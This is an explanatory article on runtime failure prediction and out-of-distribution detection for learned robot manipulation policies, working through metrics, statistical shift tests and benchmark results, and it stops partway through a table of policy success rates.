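# Predicting When a Learned Robot Policy Will Fail, Compared with Flagging Unfamiliar Observations

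## What does a learned robot policy do, and what can a runtime monitor watch?

A learned robot policy is a function that turns a robot's observations into actions. Engineers usually train one by imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task, often a few hundred times, and a neural network learns from the recordings to imitate them. Such policies fail, sometimes without warning, so researchers run a second program alongside them, called a runtime monitor, that follows each attempt (or "rollout") and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Some monitors compute a novelty score, which measures how much the current observation differs from the training data. Others are failure predictors, which estimate whether the rollout will end badly.

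Square, a standard test task, illustrates the difference between an unfamiliar observation and a failure. It is one of the robomimic tasks that date back to *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). A simulated arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg that is only slightly smaller than the nut. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks Square as the hardest of the three robomimic tasks it uses. A common training set contains 200 demonstrations by skilled operators. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports that the nut's starting position in these demonstrations has a standard deviation of 33.4 millimetres along one horizontal axis but only 1.4 millimetres along the other. A policy trained on them has therefore never seen a nut that starts five centimetres from its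 usual position along the second axis.

Suppose a real arm is doing this job on a kitchen table and somebody has changed the tablecloth. Every camera image now differs from the recordings, so a novelty monitor raises a false alarm and the robot stops, although the cloth doesn't affect the grasp and the nut would have gone onto the peg. The monitor can also miss a failure if the old cloth is back and everything looks as it did in training, but the nut slips out of the gripper. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates six ways a single policy can fail at this task: the arm never picks up the nut, loses it early, loses it late, or leaves it on the peg at one of three tilts.

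### How the policy chooses its actions

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses regression to predict the action a demonstrator took given an observation. This is a problem because people handle the same situation in different ways. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) gives the example of a T-shaped block that the robot can approach from the left or the right. If a network averages the two approaches, the robot moves straight toward the middle, which no demonstrator did.

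Diffusion policies get round this by sampling. During training, noise goes onto a demonstrated sequence of actions and the network learns to estimate that noise. At run time the process starts from pure noise in the shape of an action sequence, removes some of the estimated noise, and repeats until a clean sequence remains, with the current observation as an input at every round. Because the starting noise is random, the same observation can yield "go left" on one draw and "go right" on the next. Flow matching is a close relative. Here the network outputs a velocity v, the direction in which to move the noisy actions A given the observation o, and the sampler takes small steps along it:

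A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, take ten such steps with δ = 0.1.

The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out only the first part before the policy makes a new observation and replans. In π0, a chunk holds 50 actions, and the robot can run up to 50 per second. The unused end of one chunk covers the same moments as the start of the next, so a monitor can check whether the two plans agree. A monitor that uses the policy's internal state gets new data only when the policy replans. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which the policy replanned every eight actions, or 0.4 seconds, long enough for a dropped nut to fall almost 80 centimetres.

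π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Black and colleagues started from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which had learned from internet data, and added a network of 300 million parameters for the actions. Its input is two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. One VLA can attempt many tasks, including tasks that nobody demonstrated, but it does them less well: *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, cites success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks from training and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, still puts VLAs well short of human reliability, and lists lighting, the pose of an object and the phrasing of the instruction among the things that upset them.

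### What a monitor can read

A monitor has roughly five kinds of material to work with.

- Camera images. The detector that Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built runs its own image network on the current camera views and has no access to the inside of the policy.
- The policy's embedding, the vector of internal features by which the network represents an observation. *SAFE* reads it from the final layer, just before the network turns it into actions. In a flow-matching policy the embedding also depends on the random starting noise, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compute it from one noise sample that never changes.
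- Sampled actions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, draw a batch of chunks for the same observation and measure how scattered they are. Seligmann and colleagues make do with one chunk per step and compare it with what was left of the previous one.
- The video of the rollout so far. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a model that judges from it which phase the task is in, whether it has failed and whether it is complete. Agia puts questions about the robot's progress to a vision-language model.
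- Past outcomes, meaning earlier rollouts with a label for success or failure. These serve to train the monitor. Xu and colleagues use successes only, while *SAFE* needs both.

Many monitors combine these signals. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses a simple regression with three inputs: features of the actions, a running average of the embedding, and an estimate of how the scene differs from the training data, based on the first image and the instruction.

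A monitor can use the same signal to measure novelty or to predict failure. For example, the distance between the current embedding and the embeddings of the training data is a novelty score. A small network trained on labelled rollouts can instead learn to predict failure from the same embedding.

### Before the failure or during it

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) separates retrospective monitors, which report a violation once it appears in the measurements, from predictive monitors, which forecast how the system will behave. Strictly, prediction means raising an alarm before the failure, and detection means raising one once the failure is under way. Robot-learning papers use these terms more loosely, and "failure detection" in a title often covers both.

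Drawing that line requires a moment when the failure begins. Podolinsky and colleagues use the time when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or stalls so badly that somebody has to step in. Römer and colleagues instead define their target as whether the policy would fail to finish if it ran until the time limit, which requires no such moment.

Liu and colleagues point out that the arm may look fine even when the next chunk of actions is about to make the task fail. Their predictor therefore uses the current image features and the proposed chunk to estimate the features after those actions, then passes that estimate to the same classifier that judges the current image.

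The amount of warning needed depends on the type of failure. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point when the failure can no longer be averted, and that point may come well after the mistake. For example, an arm can try again after dropping a nut, but not after dropping a glass. Agia wants a fast alarm for erratic motion, which may lead to a collision, but accepts a slower one for a robot that has only stopped making progress.

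### Four kinds of rollout

Crossing the look of the scene with the result of the rollout gives four cases.

| | The rollout succeeds | The rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | The nut goes onto the peg as in the demonstrations. No alarm should sound. | The nut slips on the usual table. A novelty score can stay low; a failure predictor should react. |
| Unfamiliar scene | The cloth is new and the nut goes onto the peg. A novelty alarm stops the robot for nothing. | The cloth is new and the gripper closes on air. Both alarms should sound. |

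Seligmann and colleagues argue that novelty alone is not a sufficient signal of failure. A policy may cope with an out-of-distribution (OOD) state, one from conditions other than those of the training data, and it may fail through inconsistent planning even when its observations are familiar. Römer and colleagues propose a test in which a good failure score should be lower for successes in unfamiliar scenes than for failures in familiar ones. This is the comparison that a pure novelty score is most likely to get wrong.

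The rows describe the scene as the experimenters set it up, but the observations can change during the run. When Xu and colleagues ran novelty-type scores on the Square task, the scores jumped as the gripper lost the nut. A novelty alarm can therefore catch a failure in a familiar scene if the failure itself looks new, but in this case the alarm would come only when the nut was already falling.

### How to score a monitor

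Ten invented rollouts are enough to show the usual measures. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) reports that Square demonstrations average 151 steps, so we can suppose that successes finish by step 200 and failures run to a limit of 400. The novelty score depends mostly on the cloth and is high from the start when the cloth is new. Each monitor raises an alarm when its score passes 0.5.

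| Rollout | Cloth | Result | Highest novelty score | Highest failure score | Mistake at step | Failure predictor's alarm at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | success | 0.10 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 2 | old | success | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 3 | old | success | 0.20 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 4 | old | success | 0.25 | 0.60 | – | 70 |
| 5 | new | success | 0.85 | 0.30 | – | – |
| 6 | new | success | 0.90 | 0.35 | – | – |
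| 7 | old | nut slips | 0.30 | 0.80 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | old | nut tilted on peg | 0.17 | 0.55 | 130 | 160 |
| 9 | new | nut never picked up | 0.80 | 0.90 | 80 | 60 |
| 10 | new | nut slips | 0.95 | 0.45 | 110 | – |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm at any point. The failure predictor flags three of the four failures (0.75), and the novelty alarm flags two (0.50). The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts with no alarm. It is five of six (0.83) for the predictor and four of six (0.67) for the novelty alarm. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, so a monitor can't score well just because most rollouts succeed.

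Even with a good pair of rates, how far to trust a single alarm depends on how often the policy fails. Three of the predictor's four alarms are right in this set, where 40 percent of the rollouts fail. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the failure rate. If only one rollout in twenty failed and the two rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in five would be right.

All of this depends on the threshold. Researchers choose it using a calibration set of reserved rollouts, often by conformal prediction, a statistical method that can cap the false-alarm rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked failure has a higher score than a randomly picked success. The table contains 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failure score ranks 22 of them correctly (0.92), and the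 novelty score ranks 16 correctly (0.67). *SAFE* computes the AUROC the same way, from the highest score in each rollout, because crossing the threshold once is enough to raise an alarm.

Detection time is the step of the first alarm in a failed rollout, divided by the rollout's length. Papers differ in how they count failures that the monitor misses. Römer and colleagues average over detected failures only, which gives the predictor a detection time of 0.25. *SAFE*, like Liu and colleagues, counts each miss as 1, which gives 0.44. The first convention gives a misleadingly good score to a monitor that catches a few easy failures early and misses the rest.

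A third monitor could be a clock that raises an alarm if a run is still going at step 400. Every successful run has finished by then, so the alarm is never false.

| Measure | Novelty alarm | Failure predictor | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| True negative rate | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
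| Detection time, misses as 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Failures flagged by the time of the mistake | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The clock scores perfectly on four measures, but its alarm comes too late to save any of the nuts. The last row uses a score that Römer and colleagues proposed to correct for this, and that Liu and colleagues also use. It gives a detected failure one minus its detection time instead of a full point, then averages the result with the true negative rate. The clock gets 0.50, the same as a monitor that never sounds and one that always sounds at the first step. Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter rule and give credit only for alarms at or before the mistake. Under that rule the novelty alarm ties with the predictor, but the cloth triggered both of its credited alarms and also set it off in two successful rollouts.

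Real monitors can behave like the clock unintentionally. Römer and colleagues found that scores summed over a whole rollout identify failures mostly because failed rollouts last longer. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, STAC, the part of Agia's monitor that compares successive chunks, raised its alarms only after the average successful rollout would have ended. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested a clock deliberately in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. The clock raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95 percent of the successful ones, which was 49 to 158 steps after the failure had begun. Their own monitor, which reads the policy's internal features, took 10 to 28 steps. That is much faster, but it is still detection because the failure was already under way.

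## What should "out of distribution" mean for a robot?

In the tablecloth example, a scene counts as unfamiliar because somebody changed it. Researchers use "out of distribution" (OOD) in different ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) uses it in the usual sense, for inputs from outside the training distribution. In *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026), the label depends on where a task comes from. A policy learns ten tasks from one part of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and every attempt at ten tasks from another part counts as OOD, whether or not it succeeds. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) assumes that a policy in an OOD state can no longer advance the task. If a policy put a nut onto its peg beside a new tablecloth, the scene would be OOD in the survey's sense, but not under this last assumption, because the policy could still advance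 the task.

### Unfamiliar data and unreliable models

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, separate two ideas that "out of distribution" covers. A distributional shift occurs when the test data and training data come from different distributions, for example when engineers train a delivery drone's vision on daytime images and then fly it at night. Functional uncertainty concerns where a particular trained model's predictions can be trusted. Distributional shift describes whole populations of data, so it suits questions such as how much the average error will rise at night. Functional uncertainty applies to single predictions and depends on what the robot does with them. For the drone, failing to notice a distant bird matters less than failing to notice a tree right in front of it.

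A model can be unreliable even when training and deployment follow exactly the same distribution, because it learns from a finite sample. Suppose an event happens in one run out of 500. About two thirds of training sets of 200 demonstrations would not contain it, and a policy trained on one of those sets may fail when the event occurs.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured this gap for image classifiers. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, then calculated how many of its errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated this detector on 54 combinations of dataset and network, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution. In the combinations most favourable to the detector, those outside images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no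 label for, so it was bound to get them wrong. Even then, the median share of errors caught was below 93 percent, and the missed errors were on ordinary test images. When the outside images were blurred or brightened, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

It is also unclear where "outside" begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. They suggest that one could call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is unambiguous, but it applies only to the set as a whole, not to any single image in it.

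*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses both ideas and adds a check that the system is working in the conditions its engineers intended. The paper tests a network that looks for the runway in 2,212 simulated views from landing aircraft and makes an error in 20 percent of them. A monitor of four image properties, such as brightness, caught a fifth of these errors, but it also rejected 15 percent of all images even though the network had read them correctly. A monitor of the network's internal features caught about the same share of errors and wrongly rejected only 6.6 percent of images. With a little noise added, the network was still right on 68 percent of the images, but the image monitor rejected nearly all of them. The internal monitor accepted most of them, but it also missed seven of every eight errors.

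### From single images to a closed loop

In these tests the network judges each picture separately, and its answer has no effect on the next picture. A robot's actions change what it sees next. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider three timescales:

- In a single decision, a monitor has to notice that a model is unreliable before the robot acts on its output, and the robot needs something safe to do instead.
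- Over an episode (a rollout), errors can persist and build up.
- Over the cycle of deployment and retraining, engineers choose which recordings to keep and learn from. Keeping only the crashes isn't enough, because a reliable drone rarely crashes even if its components often make mistakes.

Model-level detection becomes less reliable over an episode because the images are no longer independent. Suppose a drone's vision misses an obstacle in 10 percent of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in 100,000. But if fog causes them all, the drone may miss the obstacle in every image until they collide. Agia makes a similar point about learned policies: their failures can come from correlated errors along a rollout, which single input-output pairs don't fully reveal.

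A false-alarm rate per image is just as hard to convert into a rate per rollout. Suppose an alarm sounds on 1 percent of the images in successful Square rollouts of 151 steps. If the images were independent, the alarm would interrupt 78 percent of those rollouts. If the same few rollouts set it off at every step, it would interrupt only 1 percent. Conformal prediction doesn't remove this problem by itself. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the conformal guarantee does not automatically hold when data are correlated over time or the environment changes.

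Correlation between observations also causes shifts in normal operation. Engineers train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips, but each trip usually has only one kind of weather, so its images differ from the training set as a whole. The robot can also cause the shift itself. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that learns from slow, cautious flights how others react to it. If it then flies aggressively, its predictions of their reactions may be dangerously wrong.

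### A definition based on the task

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, define OOD by its effect on the robot's performance. Each rollout has a cost between 0 and 1. For grasping, this is 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't. Let C(D) be the policy's expected cost in environments from the training distribution D, and C(D′) its expected cost in the new ones. The new environments are OOD if

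C(D′) > C(D)

and within distribution otherwise, however strange they look. A new tablecloth that doesn't affect the grasp is therefore not a shift.

The robot knows neither of these expected costs. Farid and colleagues deal with C(D) during training, using PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the training environments they choose a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. Training turns it into a posterior P, from which they draw one policy and keep it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of that policy is no higher than

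C̄ = C(S) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

Here C(S) is the average cost in the m training environments, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training has moved from the prior. The bound tightens with more environments and loosens with a larger divergence, so training minimises the whole sum. This bound holds for the single policy that the robot will use, whereas traditional PAC-Bayes bounds hold only for an average over many policies drawn from P.

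The robot then runs the policy in n new environments, with average cost C(S′). If the new environments are no worse than the old ones, the expected cost is still at most C̄. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to exceed its expectation. It gives an upper limit on the p-value, the probability of an average at least this bad without a shift:

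p ≤ exp(−2nτ²), where τ = C(S′) − C̄, or 0 if that is negative

Farid and colleagues report C̄ = 0.1 with δ = 0.01 for an arm trained to grasp 500 simulated mugs. Suppose we now give the arm bowls and declare a shift when the limit on p falls below 0.05.

| Failures | Trials | τ | Upper limit on p | Shift declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.039 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.008 | yes |
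| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.082 | no |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.007 | yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.17 | no |

The verdict after two failures depends on a bound of 0.1. With 500 mugs, the formula above can't give a bound below 0.14, even if the arm never fails in training and the posterior equals the prior. With a bound of 0.14, two failures give 0.052, so the test needs a third. The inequality from which Farid and colleagues derive the formula is tighter and does allow a bound of 0.1.

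Their other test computes a confidence interval for the increase in cost. It subtracts C̄ and a margin γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) from the observed average, and flags a shift if the result is positive. The false-alarm rate is then at most δ + δ′. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the margin for three trials is 0.73, so if all three fail, the lower bound on the increase in expected cost is 0.17.

Each test has a counterpart that uses a lower bound on C(D) to declare that conditions are within distribution. If neither the test nor its counterpart is conclusive, the answer is "unknown". For a policy that seldom fails, it takes much longer to show that conditions are within distribution. With the mug policy, the p-value test would need at least 150 successes in a row.

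### What the experiments found

Farid and colleagues first widened the area in which the mugs could stand, which was 10 centimetres across in training. The tests detected a shift when the area was 40 centimetres across in simulation and 50 on the real arm. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the tests detected a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm.

Farid and colleagues used a drone to test how detectors respond to shifts that hardly affect performance. The drone picks a manoeuvre from a depth image, and its penalty rises as it gets closer to an obstacle. It trained among nine obstacles and was then tested among four in random places, where its expected penalty fell by only 0.02. They compared their task-driven tests with two standard OOD scores, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which treat an input as unfamiliar when none of the network's options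 scores clearly above the others. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100 percent of the test sets and MaxLogit flagged 98.6 percent, while the task-driven tests flagged 0.1 percent.

That last number follows almost directly from the definition, since a test based on cost should not respond when the cost stays the same. The standard scores' strong response to a harmless change is more informative. These scores also exceeded the 5 percent false-alarm limit on new environments from the training distribution.

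The tests can also detect a shift that the policy's input doesn't show. Farid and colleagues pointed a fan at the real drone, with wind speeds of up to about 5 metres per second. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, but the drone flew closer to the obstacles, and at full wind both tests detected a shift. The tests were less successful when the gaps between obstacles were narrower. After ten real flights the limit on p was still 0.19, so the result was "unknown".

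### Why this test can't prevent the first failure

The test can flag a problem only after the robot has failed more than once. Even if the guaranteed cost were zero, a single failure would only lower the upper bound on p to 0.14. The bound is this high partly because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1. When the outcome is just success or failure, we can calculate p exactly. If the failure rate is at most 0.1, p is 0.1 after one failure and 0.01 after two, so the robot still has to fail twice.

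The test needs more trials when the policy is weaker or the shift is smaller. If the bound only guarantees a failure rate below 40 percent, the test needs five failures in a row to detect a shift. Detecting a rise from a guaranteed 10 percent failure rate to 30 percent takes about 38 trials. The test can therefore help an owner decide whether to keep using a robot in a particular kitchen, but it can't prevent the first failure.

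The guarantee also assumes that the trials are independent, but twenty attempts in one kitchen on one afternoon may not be. It also requires the number of trials to be chosen in advance, so anyone who checks the result after every grasp will get more false alarms than the stated rate. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses them to compare robot policies, and reduces the number of trials further by scoring more than success or failure. A similar approach might help here.

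Farid and colleagues suggested using predicted costs, so that the robot wouldn't have to fail first. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do something similar with a novelty score. They use an image generator to edit images from the start of ordinary rollouts, for example by adding red light or a person near the table. They measure how far the policy's embedding of each edited image is from its embeddings of ordinary ones. They set a threshold on this distance so that the share of ordinary images above it matches the policy's usual failure rate, about 35 percent. For each kind of change, the predicted failure rate is the share of edited images above the threshold.

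Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two diffusion policies under twelve changes, in more than 500 real trials. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They considered this roughly within the noise expected from about 20 trials per condition, but chance would explain an average error of only about 10 points. The method also can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object.

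The threshold makes the number of flagged images match the number of failures, but the method doesn't require the flagged rollouts to be the ones that fail. The match therefore doesn't show that novelty predicts individual failures.

### Observation, rollout and deployment

These definitions operate at different levels, and a robot or its owner can use the answers for different things.

| Level | What counts as OOD or as trouble | Question | When the answer comes |
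|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The input is far from the training data | Has the policy seen anything like this? | Immediately |
| Rollout | The policy will not complete the task | Is this attempt going to fail? | During the attempt |
| Deployment | The expected cost is higher than in training | Does the policy do worse here than in training? | After several attempts, or beforehand from edited images |

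Most recent observation-level definitions use a distance. In *SEVI* (2026), rollouts with unfamiliar objects and cables in a USB task had distances above 8.5, while familiar ones averaged about 1.2. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), the robot compares its observation with the training data, and if the similarity is too low, it asks an expert which parts of the new scene correspond to something it knows.

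Such a distance depends on the features used to compute it. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes demonstrations on tables whose colour changes gradually. A shift detector flagged the change in the raw images and in an ordinary policy's features, but not in features trained to hide it. The same table can therefore be OOD for one policy and not for another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter criterion, under which an input is out of scope if the internal features the model relies on for its prediction are missing.

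At the rollout level, *VLA-Scope* keeps the two questions apart by using separate classifiers for the initial change. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* merges them by treating stalled progress as a sign that a rollout is out of distribution. Its progress signal had an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks the supervised detectors had not been trained on. PAC-Bayes bounds can also guarantee the error rates of a trained failure predictor at this level.

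*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as a change in one of five parts of the process: the starting state, the sensors, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the response of the world to an action, or the reward. It rejects defining a shift by its effect on performance, and treats worse performance as only a possible consequence. In one example, a robot starts on the left 70 percent of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The robot still sees "left" in 70 percent of cases, so a monitor of these observations cannot detect the change until the robot moves.

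This definition is useful to an engineer who has to find out what to repair, but less useful for deciding whether to stop the robot, because a real change may be harmless. That decision also depends on when the change begins, since a judgment based on earlier attempts can't account for a change that starts partway through the current one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests policies under 22 kinds of shift that are present from the start, and separately under changes that begin during the rollout.

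## How often does an unfamiliar scene leave the robot able to succeed?

A robot that stops whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar will abandon some attempts that would have succeeded. The number depends on how much different changes to a scene raise the novelty score, and on how well the policy performs under those changes.

### How a novelty score weighs a change

A common novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an observation is from the average training observation, using the spread of the training data as the unit. Let f be the features of the current observation, μ their average over the training data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance d is given by

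d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of their squared deviations, measured in standard deviations. If they are correlated, d² also depends on how they deviate together. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9 and both are one standard deviation above average, d² is about 1. If one is above and the other below, d² is 20, because that combination is rare in the training data.

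Suppose a policy for the Square task has only two features, which are uncorrelated in the training data. One tracks the colour of the tabletop. The other estimates the nut's position along the axis on which the demonstrations vary most (standard deviation 33.4 millimetres). The gripper moves to the estimated position and can tolerate an error of 10 millimetres. In both cases below, the nut is actually at its average position.

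| Case | Background feature | Position feature | Distance d | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tablecloth | 6 standard deviations off | correct | 6 | The same as before, and the grasp works |
| Misleading reflection on the nut | normal | 0.5 standard deviations off | 0.5 | Closes the gripper 17 millimetres from the nut |

If both features follow a normal distribution, a training observation has a distance above d with probability exp(−d²/2). This probability is one in 66 million for the tablecloth and 88 percent for the reflection. A threshold low enough to catch the missed grasp would raise an alarm on 88 percent of ordinary observations. The formula contains no term for the action, so it gives no extra weight to a feature that steers the gripper.

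### From pixels to the policy's embedding

Many monitors compute the score on the policy's embedding instead of the image. This helps if the policy has learned to ignore changes that don't matter. Römer and colleagues argue that anomalies in the embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw observation.

Majumdar and colleagues found some support for this on a real robot arm. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. Distances in the policy's embedding correctly predicted that the table height would do more harm. Across all twelve changes, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other.

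An embedding can still contain a lot of harmless detail, and the Mahalanobis distance can magnify it. Suppose training shrinks the background feature to a hundredth of its size, so that it hardly affects anything. The new tablecloth then moves the feature a hundredth as far, but the standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor, so the distance is still 6. Seligmann and colleagues add a small constant λ to every variance to keep the calculation stable, which happens to reduce this problem. If s is the feature's standard deviation in the embedding, the tablecloth's d² becomes 36s² / (s² + λ), which is small when s² is well below λ. Majumdar and colleagues used a cosine distance, which doesn't rescale the features, so a shrunken feature counts for less.

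Seligmann and colleagues take their features from just before the policy's last layer, which is linear and turns a long feature vector into a few numbers for each action. The features can therefore move in many directions without changing the output, but the distance includes movement in these directions too.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests two embedding-based novelty scores, one from Xu and colleagues and one from Römer and colleagues. When the camera had moved, they flagged 99 and 100 percent of the failures, but also falsely flagged 68 and 78 percent of the successful rollouts. On a real robot, their false-alarm rates were 51 and 60 percent.

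### What happens if the robot stops at every shift

*VLA-Scope*, from September 2026, gives enough detail to work out how often stopping the robot in an unfamiliar scene would prevent a success. The policy is OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, fine-tuned on the ten simulated tabletop tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, such as picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate. The experimenters changed the background, the camera position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the image noise, the layout of the objects or the arm's starting pose. They ran 20 rollouts for each combination of task and change, 1,400 in all, with a limit of 220 actions per rollout.

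OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of these rollouts and failed in 649. The failure rate ranged from 27.5 percent for new layouts to 77.5 percent for new camera positions. Each of the 70 combinations of task and change produced both successes and failures, so knowing the task and the type of change is not enough to tell whether a rollout will succeed.

The first part of the monitor is a shift detector. It averages the embeddings of the first image and of the instruction, and passes them to a logistic regression trained to separate changed scenes from unchanged ones. Every test used a task left out of the detector's training. Its AUROC was 0.945, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 changed scenes and 31 of 500 unchanged ones. It flagged every camera change but only 61 percent of the new layouts.

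*VLA-Scope* uses this flag to decide when to start a failure predictor. If the robot had instead refused to start whenever the flag was raised, it would have prevented 604 failures, or 93 percent of them, but also 580 successes, or 77 percent. The other 45 failures were among the 216 rollouts in changed scenes that had no flag. About 51 percent of the flagged rollouts failed, compared with 46 percent of all rollouts in changed scenes, so the flag was only slightly better than a rule that stops every rollout in a changed scene.

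The failure predictor is another regression, which uses the detected type of change along with the robot's commands and embeddings so far. It updates its estimate after every action from the tenth onward. Its AUROC for predicting the outcome rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. The table compares several halting rules on the same 1,400 rollouts.

| Rule | Failures caught | Successes stopped | Share of alarms that are right |
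|---|---|---|---|
| Shift flag, before the first action | 604 (93%) | 580 (77%) | 51% |
| Prediction from the type of change alone | 380 (59%) | 186 (25%) | 67% |
| Failure predictor, checked at action 10 | 389 (60%) | 271 (36%) | 59% |
| Failure predictor, checked at action 30 | 377 (58%) | 104 (14%) | 78% |
| Failure predictor, checked at action 60 | 459 (71%) | 94 (13%) | 83% |
| Failure predictor, any alarm up to action 60 | 542 (84%) | 381 (51%) | 59% |

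The rule based on the type of change needs only the first observation, so it could also act before the arm moves. It catches fewer failures than the flag but stops less than a third as many attempts that would have succeeded. Identifying the type of change was more useful than only detecting a change, because the regression used past outcomes to estimate which changes lead to failure more often.

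The predictor's false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent is for a single check at action 60. Many successful runs had triggered a brief alarm earlier, so halting the robot at the first alarm would have stopped half of the successful runs. A single check can also raise a false alarm or miss a failure. In one rollout with changed lighting, the robot paused during the grasp and its estimated risk at action 60 was 52 percent, just over the threshold, but it finished the task at action 103. In another, with a changed background, the risk was 42 percent and nothing looked wrong, but the robot then barely moved for more than a hundred actions and ran out of time.

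One clear advantage of the flag is that it acts before the robot can do any damage. The median successful run took between 90 and 120 actions, so by action 60 the robot has taken at least half the actions of a typical successful run and may already have dropped something.

Other features of the experiment favour the flag. The detector was trained on the same seven types of change used in the test, whereas a robot in a home will encounter other types. A simple distance score that used only unchanged scenes had an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.945 for the detector. The calculation also leaves out unchanged scenes, where the flag would have stopped about 6 percent of runs. *VLA-Scope* evaluates its failure predictor only on changed scenes, so the flag and the predictor can't be compared on unchanged ones.

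### Which changes make policies fail

OpenVLA is an early and rather fragile policy. *VLA-Scope* took its seven types of change from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark with 10,030 changed versions of tasks from four LIBERO sets. The table gives success rates in percent for six policies that had not trained on the changes. The figures for OpenVLA, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT (a retrained version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks) come from *LIBERO-Plus*. Those for X-VLA (a smaller VLA) and π0.5 (the successor to π0) come from *Faster-WAM* (2026), and those for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026).

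| Policy | Lighting | Background | Noise | Wording | Layout | Arm's start | Camera | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 53.6 |
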